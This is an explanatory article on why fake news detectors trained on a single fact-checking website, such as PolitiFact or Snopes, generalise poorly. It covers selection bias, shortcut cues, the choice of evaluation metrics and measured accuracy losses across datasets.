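# Limits of extending fake news detectors trained on one fact-checking website to other sources, images and video

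## What is a detector trained on one fact-checking website, and what would extending it mean?

A fake news detector is a program that labels news items true or false. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They collect items that people have already judged, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its labels match those judgments as often as possible. Checking claims is slow, skilled work, so researchers tend to take the judgments from fact-checking websites, most often PolitiFact, which covers American politics, or Snopes, which covers rumours and urban legends. A *single-source detector* learns from the verdicts of one such site. Its developers may then propose extending it to other news publishers, social media posts, or photographs and video, none of which closely resemble the training data.

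How well a detector can be extended depends on what it originally learned. This is easiest to see by following one claim from the journalist to the detector's output.

### From a journalist's rating to a score

On June 16, 2015, in the speech launching his presidential campaign, Donald Trump said that US gross domestic product had been below zero in the last quarter, and added, "It's never below zero." *Donald Trump gets claim about U.S. GDP doubly wrong* (Jacobson, 2015) checked the remark for PolitiFact the same day. GDP itself was in the trillions, so Jacobson took Trump to mean GDP growth and checked the government's quarterly figures back to 1947. Growth had been negative in 42 quarters, roughly 15 percent of the time, and PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire.

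PolitiFact's six ratings, from highest to lowest, are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. PolitiFact began in 2007 at the Tampa Bay Times, a Florida newspaper, and the Poynter Institute now runs it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) puts PolitiFact's archive at more than 25,000 fact-checks.

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 statements rated by PolitiFact, most of them from 2007 to 2016, into a dataset called LIAR. Trump's GDP remark is one of the paper's examples. The statements average 17.9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and each has one of six labels: pants-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true or true. "Barely-true" is the old name of a rating that PolitiFact renamed Mostly False in July 2011. *A change in the meter* (Adair, 2011) explains that readers had complained that the old name put too much emphasis on the word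 "true". The statements are spread fairly evenly across the labels, with between 2,063 and 2,638 each, except for pants-fire, which has 1,050.

In a copy of LIAR on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, each row contains the statement, subject tags, the speaker's name, job, state and party, the occasion, and a tally of the speaker's ratings. There is no column for evidence, so Jacobson's 42 quarters are not included.

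Most researchers then reduce the six labels to two. Pants-fire, false and barely-true become "fake"; half-true, mostly-true and true become "real". Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, calls this the conventional cut, and it makes 43.6 percent of LIAR's test statements fake. Trump's remark is clearly on the fake side, but the two labels describe claims near the middle less well. In 2015 Scott Surovell, a Virginia state delegate, said that coal's decline started when natural gas took off under George W. Bush. Gorman (2015), in *Surovell says decline in coal started under George W. Bush*, found that the switch from coal to gas dated from the 1990s and sped up under Bush, and that analysts gave Bush little of the credit or blame. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True and LIAR stores it as half-true, but the cut turns it into "real", the same label that a completely accurate statement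 gets.

Verma concedes that the line between barely-true and half-true is debatable, and other researchers group the ratings differently. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) divides LIAR into three classes. Its "true" class of 9,237 statements includes every rating from true down to barely-true, which PolitiFact now calls Mostly False.

With the labels settled, training can start. One simple and common method, logistic regression, turns each statement into a list of numbers *x*, with one entry for every word or word pair in the vocabulary. It learns a weight for each entry, adds up the weighted entries, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

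$$P(\text{fake} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose that the weights for "never", "zero", "gross domestic" and the rest of Trump's sentence come to 0.8. The score is then 0.69, and with a threshold of 0.5 the detector outputs "fake". The answer is correct, but the detector used no economic figures to reach it. If the American economy had never shrunk, the same sentence would have received the same score.

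### Other collections, and labels for whole publishers

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) contains whole articles instead of single claims, along with their images and the tweets that spread them. The PolitiFact part has 432 fake and 624 real articles, mostly about politics. The other part relies on GossipCop, a site that scored celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles.

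Several datasets take their claims from Snopes. *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) used 4,341 Snopes claims, along with web articles about each. *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (2019) describes a Snopes corpus that, unlike LIAR, includes the evidence passages behind each verdict.

In all of these, someone at a fact-checking site assessed each item individually, with one large exception. About 90 percent of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, so the site supplied few real ones. Shu and colleagues added articles from E! Online, an entertainment publisher, and labelled all of them real because of where they were published.

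Some collections label every article by its publisher's grade. NELA-GT-2020 has 1,779,127 articles from 519 publishers and takes its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, according to the survey *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021). This method makes it possible to label more articles than any team of journalists could rate one at a time, but it can mislabel individual articles. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and close to what the BBC and others carried that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail has a low grade. A detector can also do well on labels like these merely by recognising the publisher.

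### Classifiers, prompted models and systems that look things up

The logistic regression above is a *trained classifier*, and so is a much larger neural network such as RoBERTa, which its developers first train on a large amount of ordinary text and then adjust on labelled examples. On LIAR, larger models have been little more accurate. Wang's best model in 2017 chose the correct label out of six for 27.4 percent of the test statements, compared with 20.8 percent for always guessing the most common label. With two labels, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) reached 62.4 percent with a linear model in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, about the same as an earlier result of 62 percent for RoBERTa. Always answering "real" would score about 56 percent.

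A *prompted language model* works from a written description of the task and needs no labelled examples. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) includes a prompt to fact-check a statement and reply with one of PolitiFact's six ratings, each defined in one line. A variant adds "no verdict" for when there is too little information. Strictly speaking, such a detector has not learned from PolitiFact, but it still depends on the site if the prompt uses its rating scale or if the developer chooses the threshold using its claims.

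*Retrieval* means looking up outside evidence before judging an item. Popat and colleagues built an early retrieval system, DeClarE, in 2018. It submits the claim to a search engine, takes the top 30 results, and extracts a relevant 100-word passage from each article. A neural network scores the claim against each passage, using the wording and the article's source, and the system averages the scores. Popat and colleagues removed pages from Snopes and PolitiFact because the search could otherwise have returned the verdict itself. But the network still learned which sources and phrasings to trust from one site's verdicts at a time, so a detector that uses retrieval can still be single-source.

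There is a good argument that text alone is often not enough. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight experts and an AI model examine claims from 29 datasets. All nine concluded that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess properly without a search. Some claims lack the necessary context. For example, nobody can check what "the senator" said without knowing which senator.

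### What the scores measure

Published detectors are usually reported with several standard scores, and the same detector can do well on one and poorly on another. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of a GPT-based classifier on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, excluding those rated Half True. The counts below are calculated from the rates it reports at a threshold of 0.742 and are accurate to within rounding.

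| PolitiFact's verdict | Detector: false | Detector: true |
|---|---|---|
| False or Mostly False | 1,778 | 180 |
| True or Mostly True | 69 | 132 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all items that the detector labels correctly, here 1,910 of 2,159, or 88.5 percent. A program that called every claim false would score higher, at 90.7 percent. *Precision* is the share of the detector's "false" labels that are right, 1,778 of 1,847, or 96.3 percent. *Recall* is the share of the false claims that it catches, 1,778 of 1,958, or 90.8 percent. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), which gives 93.5 percent here and would fall sharply if either of them were low. Precision, recall and F1 can also be calculated for the true claims, where recall is 65.7 percent and F1 only 51.5 percent. Some papers report the average of the two F1 scores as macro-F1, which is 72.5 percent here.

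The detector's precision is high largely because 91 percent of the items in this collection are false, a share called the *base rate*. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall for each class, were run on 1,000 items of which only 100 were false. It would correctly flag 91 of the false items but also wrongly flag 309 of the 900 true ones, so its precision would drop to 23 percent.

Two further scores depend only on how the detector ranks items, not on a threshold. *AUC* is the chance that a random false item gets a more suspect score than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Average precision* is the mean of the precision values measured at each false item, going down the ranking from the most suspect. If three items rank false, true, false, the precision is 1 at the first false item and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. AUC for the same ranking is 0.5, since only one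 of the two false items outranks the true one. Verma considers average precision more informative than AUC when false items are rare, but guessing gives roughly the base rate, so the figure means little without the base rate.

None of these scores measures how a detector performs on items unlike those in the test. Researchers most often use a *random split*: they train on part of a collection, chosen at random, and test on the rest. Verma did this with a widely used corpus of Reuters articles and articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, and a linear classifier made 68 errors on 7,766 test articles. The result is a fair estimate of performance on more articles from the same corpus. It applies elsewhere only if the items have the same make-up as the corpus, and a difference in make-up is called *distribution shift*. The inputs can change in topic, wording or length, the base rate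 can change, or the labels can change meaning, so that the same sentence should be labelled "fake" in one collection and "real" in the other. A change in the labels' meaning is a particular problem because a detector cannot match both sets of labels, however well it ranks items.

### Three ways to extend a detector

Moving to **other publishers and fact-checkers** can bring in all of these shifts. The subject may change from taxes to celebrity divorces. Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues warned in *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017) that fact-checking sites tend to stick to one domain. Length also changes, from LIAR's 18 tokens to several hundred words for an article. The base rate of false claims changes too. In the data of Popat and colleagues, 73 percent of the Snopes claims are false, compared with 48 percent of the PolitiFact claims. Neither figure describes news in general,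 because editors choose what to check. PolitiFact, for example, looks for statements that are significant, likely to spread, and likely to make a typical person wonder whether they are true.

The ratings are harder to carry across. Researchers who combine sites need a *label mapping*, a rule that converts each site's scale into a common one. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) describes sorting the 500 most common verdicts by hand into true and false, with "mixture" and "unproven" both counted as false. The conventional two-way split of LIAR counts PolitiFact's Half True as real. A claim that is half right and half wrong can therefore get opposite training labels depending on who checked it. Thibault and colleagues avoid this conflict by keeping separate classes for "mixed" and "unknown", but a detector with only two outputs can't represent them.

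**Other platforms** pose a different problem, because a raw post often isn't what a fact-checker would call a claim. LIAR includes material from Twitter and Facebook, but in edited form. For example, one row taken from a tweet by Hillary Clinton reads "Says Paul Ryan is still endorsing Trump", where "Says" is PolitiFact's summary style. The 1,000 tweets in *That is a Known Lie* (2020) come from links inside Snopes articles, which ought to be the easiest place to find posts that make a known claim, but the researchers still had to remove by hand tweets that made some other claim or none. A detector on a live platform would encounter far more of these posts, written in slang, in fragments or as replies that make no sense without the post above them, and at a base rate that nobody has measured in advance.

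Extending the detector to **other modalities**, meaning images, audio or video, changes the input. The logistic regression above has an entry for each word but none for pixels, so it cannot use a photograph until the developer adds a second model or converts the picture into text. The labels may not fit either. FakeNewsNet has images for 783 of its 1,056 PolitiFact articles, but PolitiFact's verdict concerned the story, and a fake story can carry a genuine photograph. A genuine photograph also doesn't make a post true. It may come with a true caption that belongs to another event (an *out-of-context image*) or with a false description of what it shows (a *miscaptioned image*). In the out-of-context case, neither the caption nor the picture would be false when checked separately.

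## What does data from one fact-checking website teach a detector?

A detector trained on one fact-checking website learns only from the claims that the site's editors chose to check. Journalists can rate just a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users say, and they don't pick that fraction at random. Their choices determine which topics, names and phrasings appear in the training data, and how often each appears with a false verdict.

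### How fact-checkers choose their claims

PolitiFact's journalists look through speeches, transcripts, press releases, television and social media for statements about topics in the news. They consider whether a statement is significant and likely to spread. According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, they also ask whether it rests on a verifiable fact, which excludes opinions, and whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong.

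That last question affects which true statements enter a dataset. A journalist has already guessed the verdict before selecting a claim, and a true statement is much more likely to be selected if it sounds false. The "real" class in a PolitiFact dataset therefore leans towards surprising statements and contains very few of the dull true ones that fill most speeches and news reports.

PolitiFact doesn't balance the parties by quota either. Hine (2025) explains in *‘How about a little less Trump?’* that its journalists try to check all sides "without keeping count", but more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly mislead. They have checked Donald Trump more than 1,000 times since 2011.

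Snopes staff instead write about whatever people are asking about or searching for, which they gauge from searches on the site, emails, comments, and trends on Google and social media. Much of their output covers politics, but much also covers doctored photographs, viral rumours and purported trivia. The editors turn down a few subjects, such as whether God exists.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, gives more weight to reach and harm. For example, its team would usually check a false claim by the prime minister on national radio before one by a local councillor on local radio (Full Fact, 2025). The team also favours claims that keep coming back, such as those that confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, a mistake it has seen well over 50 times. Full Fact's *How we fact check* adds that the core topics come from the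 Ipsos MORI Issues Index, a poll about the issues the British public cares about most. Unlike the two American sites, Full Fact gives no ratings, a policy it defends in its *Frequently asked questions*. A developer who wanted to train on its work would first have to turn written conclusions into labels.

True claims can also drop out at a later stage. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) describes how FactCheck.org, another American site, asks whoever made a doubtful statement for evidence. If the evidence is good, the journalists don't go on to a full fact-check, so the site's archive has no record that the claim was checkable and correct.

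Because fact-checkers' policies differ so much, they choose different claims even when they are watching the same event. Allein and Moens report that, in four debates from the 2016 American presidential campaign, only one of 880 sentences was picked by all nine fact-checking outlets studied.

### How little two sites overlap

*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact, the two sites that supply most training data. The researchers collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and automatically matched claims that convey the same information in different words. About 6.5 percent of the claims matched (749 from Snopes and 722 from PolitiFact), so the sites mostly checked different claims. The verdicts on matching claims almost never contradicted each other after the researchers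 allowed for differences in rating scales and wording.

Part of the gap is unsurprising, since Snopes covers many rumours that have nothing to do with politics. But overlap is also low between political fact-checkers. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Lim (2018) that compared PolitiFact with The Fact Checker, a Washington Post feature, on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Both had checked only 10 percent of the statements.

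The sites also differ in their mix of verdicts. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65 percent of Snopes's fact-checks ended in True or Mostly True, against 10.95 percent of PolitiFact's. Neither share is fixed. In LIAR, whose PolitiFact statements mostly date from 2007 to 2016, about a third have one of those two ratings. In the older data of Popat and colleagues, Snopes had the larger share of false claims, though the grouping of middle ratings may partly explain this. A detector trained on LIAR would face a different base rate even on PolitiFact's later work.

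Events and individual writers also affect a website's data. The number of fact-checks from the American sites peaked around the 2020 election and also rose when the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes and PolitiFact each had one author who wrote more than 20 percent of the site's articles. Snopes had only 13 authors in the whole period, compared with 177 at PolitiFact. Fact-checkers usually reword the claim in a summary line, and many datasets store that line, so one person's phrasing could make up a noticeable part of the training text.

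### Whether selection has a political slant

Political patterns in what American fact-checkers cover are easy to misread. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. They searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians. False statements were 88.1 percent more likely than true ones to mention a Democrat and 26.5 percent less likely to mention a Republican.

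These figures concern the people named in a claim, who often did not make it. The false statements that mentioned politicians expressed more contempt, anger and disgust than the true ones and were more likely to be pro-Republican, so many of them look like attacks on Democrats by their opponents.

Chuai and colleagues give two reasons to expect such an asymmetry. Earlier research found that people on the right are more likely to believe and share misinformation, so there may be more false material about Democrats to check. Fact-checkers may also target one side more often, as some small-scale evidence suggested. A collection of checked claims cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it omits the claims that editors did not check.

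In *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to judge whether each fact-checking article improved or damaged the image of the politicians and parties in it. Each website's score is the number of positive portrayals minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of portrayals, so it runs from −1 to 1. PolitiFact scored −0.10 overall and Snopes −0.28. For Trump alone, PolitiFact scored −0.48 and Snopes −0.61.

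The study treats zero as neutral, which assumes that a fair fact-checker would praise and criticise politicians equally. That standard is questionable for a site whose job is to correct errors. An article that corrects a politician will damage that politician's image however fairly the editors chose it, and some politicians make more false statements than others. Singh and colleagues call the pattern a form of media bias, but one "stemming from inequity of coverage rather than a departure from truth". *PolitiFact is not biased* (Holan, 2018) gives the site's own defence, that a party whose members make a series of inaccurate statements will naturally get more checks.

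A detector's developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the training examples are the same whether the cause is the supply of false claims or the editors' preferences. In those examples, a Democrat's name appears with a false verdict more often than a Republican's does. If the detector is then applied to a stream where Democrats' names appear mainly in routine reports of votes and appointments, the association it learned will produce false alarms.

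### How selection produces shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether an item is true. Selection can create a shortcut even if claims about every subject are equally reliable. Let *x* be some feature of a claim, such as a politician's name. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a checked claim with that feature is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid x, \text{checked})}{P(\text{true} \mid x, \text{checked})} = \frac{P(\text{false} \mid x)}{P(\text{true} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{false}, x)}{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{true}, x)}$$

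The first factor on the right measures how often claims with this feature are false, whether or not the site checks them. The second measures how much more readily the site's editors check the false ones than the true ones. A classifier trained on the site's verdicts estimates only the product of these two factors.

Suppose people make 1,000 statements about politician A and 1,000 about politician B, and 200 in each group are false. A fact-checking site checks 60 of the false statements about A but only 20 of the false ones about B, perhaps because A is in power. It also checks 20 true statements about each. In the resulting dataset, 75 percent of the statements about A are false, against 50 percent for B. A logistic regression trained only on the politician's name would give A's name a weight about 1.1 higher than B's (the natural logarithm of 3), although statements about the two are false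 equally often. Collecting ten times as many verdicts under the same policy would make the estimate of that weight more precise but would not remove the difference.

Zhou and colleagues found cues of this kind in FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles built on PolitiFact and GossipCop. They trained a logistic regression on only the words in the titles. The words with the largest weights for unreliable articles were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". For reliable articles they were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". None of these words has much to do with whether a story is true. A report that Brad Pitt had attended an awards ceremony would contain cues for both labels, and the detector would weigh them against each other with no information about whether he attended.

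Zhou and colleagues blame the fact-checkers' selection of articles. Most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities, while the reliable ones had less sensational titles on more varied subjects. The real articles that Shu and colleagues added from E! Online probably contributed too, since "season" and "awards" are words one would expect from an entertainment publisher.

The title-only model was right about 78 percent of the time. BERT, a much larger neural network that used both title and article, reached 81 percent. Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison as a general check on datasets. If a simple model relies on unreasonable words and a sophisticated one barely beats it, the dataset probably contains unwanted cues. On a collection of Reddit posts, their word-count model did slightly better than the published BERT result, with 86.91 percent against 86.44.

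However, about 75 percent of the full FakeNewsNet collection is real, so a program that always answered "real" would score 75 percent on that mix. Neither model learned very much compared with that baseline, and the word list is better evidence of a shortcut than the 78 percent score is.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. FakeNewsNet's builders used a search engine to find the original article behind each fact-check, and the search sometimes returned the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues found an article labelled "unreliable" that reported celebrities' condolences after a terrorist attack in New York and included their tweets. Training on that example strengthens a detector's association between celebrities and falsehood.

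### Three tests for a dataset

Thibault and colleagues developed three tests for such problems and ran them on dozens of datasets, including LIAR and LIAR-New, a later collection of 1,957 PolitiFact claims from October 2021 to November 2022.

To check for telltale keywords, the researchers take the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, excluding function words such as "the". They train a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from those words alone. Guessing at random in proportion to the labels would give a macro-F1 of about 50 percent. If the random forest does much better, a handful of words is enough to predict many of the labels.

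LIAR and LIAR-New both pass, but TruthSeeker2023 fails, although its labels also come from PolitiFact. Its builders took 1,400 PolitiFact claims, searched Twitter for keywords from each, and had crowdworkers check which tweets matched. This produced about 180,000 tweets, labelled according to the original claims. Nearly all the tweets that mention a politician other than Trump are labelled false, as are nearly all those containing "michigan", "vaccines" or "pfizer". Tweets containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true. This is probably because each verdict covers, on average, almost 130 tweets that share the claim's keywords, so the keywords predict the verdict. In LIAR, each verdict covers a single statement, and the same common words appear in both true and false statements.

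Passing this test rules out only the crudest shortcuts. The test covers just forty words, and a statement of 18 tokens may contain none of them. It also doesn't cover combinations of rarer words or LIAR's other columns, such as the speaker's name and past ratings.

**Dates.** An item's date can also reveal its label, for example if a dataset's builders collected the false items during one news event and the true ones later. A detector could then do well by recognising the event. To test for this, Thibault and colleagues train a random forest on the date alone, counted in days from the first item. For tweets without a date, they use the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which reflect when it was posted.

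LIAR-New passes the test, but it spans only 13 months, so we can't infer much about a longer collection from this result. The test can't be run on LIAR because it has no dates, which is a real gap for a dataset that covers about a decade of American politics. The problem can arise even within a single site, since a set of 1,022 Snopes rumours collected between May and November 2017 has a significant link between date and label. The worst cases are Twitter15 and Twitter16, two widely used Twitter datasets, where predicting labels from time alone gives an F1 score above 80 percent.

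**Some claims are too vague or incomplete to assess.** For the third test, experts sorted claims into those with enough context to assess, those that need a web search, and those that can't be assessed even with a search. A dataset passes if at least 75 percent of its claims are in the first two groups. LIAR and LIAR-New both fail, so by this measure more than a quarter of their claims are impossible to assess.

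The human estimates are rough because the experts judged about 42 claims per dataset. At that sample size, a share near 75 percent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. An AI annotator judged 300 claims per dataset and was typically a little more generous, but its judgments led to similar conclusions overall.

PolitiFact rated one statement in LIAR-New false because it had appeared with a fake video. The statement in the dataset doesn't mention the video and would be true on its own. The journalist's verdict was correct, but the label depends on a video that the detector isn't given. From such examples, the detector can only learn whatever else the false items have in common. Thibault and colleagues warn that when researchers compare text-only methods on data like this, the method that scores best may simply be the one that is best at learning these shortcuts.

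LIAR doesn't have the obvious keyword problem that makes some other datasets almost useless, which is one reason scores on it are so much lower. But many of its statements lack the information a detector would need to judge their truth without relying on shortcuts.

### When truth and provenance cannot be told apart

Verma gives a more general argument for why a high score can be misleading. The argument divides each document into its factual content, *c*, which determines whether it is true, and a *provenance signature*, *s*, which consists of the publisher's style, formatting and editorial habits. In the corpus Verma studied, for instance, the news agency's name appears in 99.21 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones.

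If the real and fake items come from different publishers, *s* predicts the label *y* in the dataset much better than it does in ordinary use. Verma writes this with mutual information, *I*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(s;y)_{\text{dataset}} \gg I(s;y)_{\text{use}}$$

Training rewards correct labels, whatever they are based on, so a detector will use either content or provenance, whichever is easier to extract. Verma concludes that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind removes the problem. Only a change in the data or in how researchers train and test can do that.

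A stronger conclusion follows in the extreme case, where content and source always go together. The eight local news items below are invented. A news agency's items open with a place name and a dash, and a rumour site's headlines are in capitals. The content rule checks each story against the public record, while the style rule uses only formatting.

| Item | Story | Matches the record? | Style | Correct label | Content rule | Style rule |
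|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City budget grew 4 percent | Yes | Agency | Real | Real | Real |
| 2 | Bridge reopened on Monday | Yes | Agency | Real | Real | Real |
| 3 | Mayor vetoed parking bill | Yes | Agency | Real | Real | Real |
| 4 | City budget tripled | No | Capitals | Fake | Fake | Fake |
| 5 | Bridge collapsed on Monday | No | Capitals | Fake | Fake | Fake |
| 6 | Mayor banned all parking | No | Capitals | Fake | Fake | Fake |
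| 7 | School enrolment fell by 200 | Yes | Capitals | Real | Real | Fake |
| 8 | Hospital closed emergency ward | No | Agency | Fake | Fake | Real |

Suppose that a developer trains on items 1 to 6. Both rules give the same answer on every item, so any measure of error calculated from those answers and the labels comes out the same for both:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} \ell\big(f_{\text{content}}(d_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \ell\big(f_{\text{style}}(d_i), y_i\big)$$

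Here *d* is an item, *f* is a rule, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Choosing a different penalty or adding 6,000 more items that follow the same pattern would not separate the two rules. A random split wouldn't either, because the held-out items also follow the pattern and both rules score 100 percent on them. The rules differ only on items 7 and 8, which the content rule gets right and the style rule gets wrong.

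The mutual information between style and label is one bit in items 1 to 6, enough to determine the label completely, but only about 0.19 bits across all eight items.

Developers do often add a preference of their own, such as the penalty on large weights that logistic regression usually includes. If *c* is +1 for "matches the record", *s* is +1 for "agency style", and their opposites are −1, the detector's total can be written as *ac* + *bs*, where *a* and *b* are the weights and a positive total means "real". In training *c* and *s* are always equal, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the error. The penalty grows with *a*² + *b*², which for a given sum is smallest when the two weights are equal. On items 7 and 8 the two terms then cancel out, so the total is zero and the detector's score is exactly 0.5. The equal weights come from the developer's preference for small weights, not from evidence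 in the six items.

Even this description is optimistic, because it assumes the detector receives *c* as an input. A detector that reads only text doesn't receive it, as with Trump's GDP remark. Unless the detector already has some information about the city or can look it up, it can rely only on style.

This applies best to real data in which the publisher determines the label, such as the E! Online articles in FakeNewsNet or a collection labelled by outlet grades. Such labels can make the problem even worse than in the table. For example, the Daily Mail's accurate report about Roy Moore is labelled "unreliable", so training would penalise a detector that judged the report on its content and reward one that recognised the newspaper.

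The strict version of this problem does not apply to LIAR. PolitiFact's journalists rated every statement individually, and the same politician can have both true and false statements in the data. No simple signature determines the label, which is consistent with LIAR passing the keyword test. A weaker form of the problem remains, because the editors' choice of claims makes some names, topics and phrases more common under one verdict. These cues help a detector, but only to a limited extent.

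The argument also fails once the training data includes enough exceptions. If the developer adds item 7, the style rule makes an error that the content rule avoids. But a large model can keep the style rule and memorise item 7, so the exceptions have to be common and varied enough that learning the content is easier than memorising them.

Information from outside the dataset can also distinguish between the rules. A developer could remove the formatting before training, give the detector the public record, or start from a language model that already contains a lot of knowledge about the world. Items 1 to 6 would still not reward the model for using that knowledge, so whether it did so would depend on the developer's training method.

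The style rule does no harm where a publisher's style still indicates how reliable it is. Some publishers are less reliable than others, so a tool that only sorts new items from the same agency and the same rumour site could rely on formatting for years. It would fail if the agency made a serious mistake or the rumour site began to copy the agency's style.

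## How much accuracy is lost when the publisher, topic or dataset changes?

A detector that relies on one site's usual names, topics or house style should get worse when those change. Researchers measure the loss by testing the detector on items from another fact-checking site, publisher, topic or period. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of the detector's advantage over guessing, depending on what changes and which score they report.

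### From PolitiFact to GossipCop

The two halves of FakeNewsNet come from different fact-checking sites, so the dataset allows a direct test of how much accuracy is lost when the site changes. In *Domain Adaptive Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, Mosallanezhad, Karami and colleagues (2022) trained eight detectors on each half and tested them on both. The table shows the results for one detector, which combines BERT with a second neural network and uses only the text.

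| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | PolitiFact | 0.824 | 0.868 |
| PolitiFact | GossipCop | 0.558 | 0.597 |
| GossipCop | GossipCop | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| GossipCop | PolitiFact | 0.695 | 0.715 |

The PolitiFact-trained detector's AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.597 when it was tested on GossipCop, a loss of about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The other seven detectors had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.61 on GossipCop.

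The F1 scores overstate how well the detector transferred. If the paper calculates F1 for the fake class, as is usual, the detector did only slightly better on each dataset than a program that labels every item fake, which would score 0.55 on GossipCop and 0.68 on PolitiFact.

The choice of data probably affects the size of the drop. About 5,000 of the 5,415 PolitiFact items come from a second collection of PolitiFact ratings, from which the researchers kept only items rated 0, 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Leaving out the middle ratings makes the test on PolitiFact easier. The high score within GossipCop may also be partly due to the E! Online articles among its real stories, which a detector can learn to recognise by publisher.

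Labels from the new site can recover much of the loss. Mosallanezhad and colleagues added 30 percent of the target site's training data, or about 1,600 stories for GossipCop. The text-only detector improved only to an AUC of 0.634, but their own system, REAL-FND, reached 0.862. REAL-FND learns to make small changes to an article's numerical representation that hide which site the article came from while keeping the fake-or-real label predictable. It also uses readers' comments and records of who shared each story.

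REAL-FND did much less well in a later comparison. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Macro- and Micro-Hierarchical Transfer Learning Framework for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection*, tested it on a version of FakeNewsNet with only 686 PolitiFact articles, and its F1 was 0.58 on PolitiFact and 0.63 on GossipCop. Training their own system on articles from both sites instead of one raised its F1 by 2.6 points on PolitiFact and 3.1 on GossipCop. The test articles come from the same two sites as the training articles, so these figures don't measure performance on an unseen site, although the paper calls the task cross-domain detection.

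### A LIAR-trained detector and a misleading success

In *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, Iceland (2023) trained twelve models on each of five datasets, including LIAR, and tested them on the other four. Most of the BERT-related neural networks scored an F1 near 50 percent on unfamiliar datasets. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many one-word rules, seemed to transfer much better. After training on LIAR, it scored higher on FakeNewsNet than on LIAR.

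The words that AdaBoost learned from LIAR make this success doubtful. The first five were "percent", "obama", "since", "obamas" and "georgia", and later ones included "medicare" and "stimulus". Only 14 percent of FakeNewsNet's titles contain any of the words it learned, so AdaBoost must give the other 86 percent the same label.

Iceland concludes that the model must be labeling many items "true". The paper's F1 seems to be for the true class, and about 75 percent of FakeNewsNet is real, so a program that labeled everything "true" would get an F1 of about 86 percent. Iceland describes AdaBoost's scores on FakeNewsNet and a COVID-19 dataset as high, but the lowest is 74.8 percent. The share of real items can explain scores like these without any transfer of knowledge from PolitiFact.

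Iceland also tested the models on fake headlines that Grover, a text-generating model, had written from the bodies of fake articles. One older method, k-nearest neighbours, detected 89 percent of them after training on one dataset but only 33 percent after training on another. These test sets contained no real headlines, so a model that labelled every headline fake would have scored 100 percent. The differences may therefore reflect how readily each model labels any headline fake more than its ability to recognise machine-written news.

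*MegaFake* (2024) describes a test that included both real and fake stories. Models trained on GossipCop's human-written stories all had accuracies below 50 percent on machine-generated stories based on GossipCop. Models trained on the machine-generated stories labeled too many of GossipCop's real stories as fake.

### Verma's audit of a 99 percent score

Verma took a detector that looked nearly perfect and changed the test conditions one at a time. The detector was trained on ISOT, the corpus of Reuters articles and articles from flagged outlets, in which the publisher largely determines the label.

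Each article in the ISOT corpus has a subject field, and the real and fake articles have no subject values in common. A classifier that used only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicates, so with a simple random split, 19 percent of the test articles appear word for word in the training data.

Removing these giveaways made little difference. A logistic regression trained on titles and text scored 0.9935 before Verma removed the duplicates and the news agency's name, and 0.9814 afterwards. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and F1 was still 0.926. With those words restored, training on 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933.

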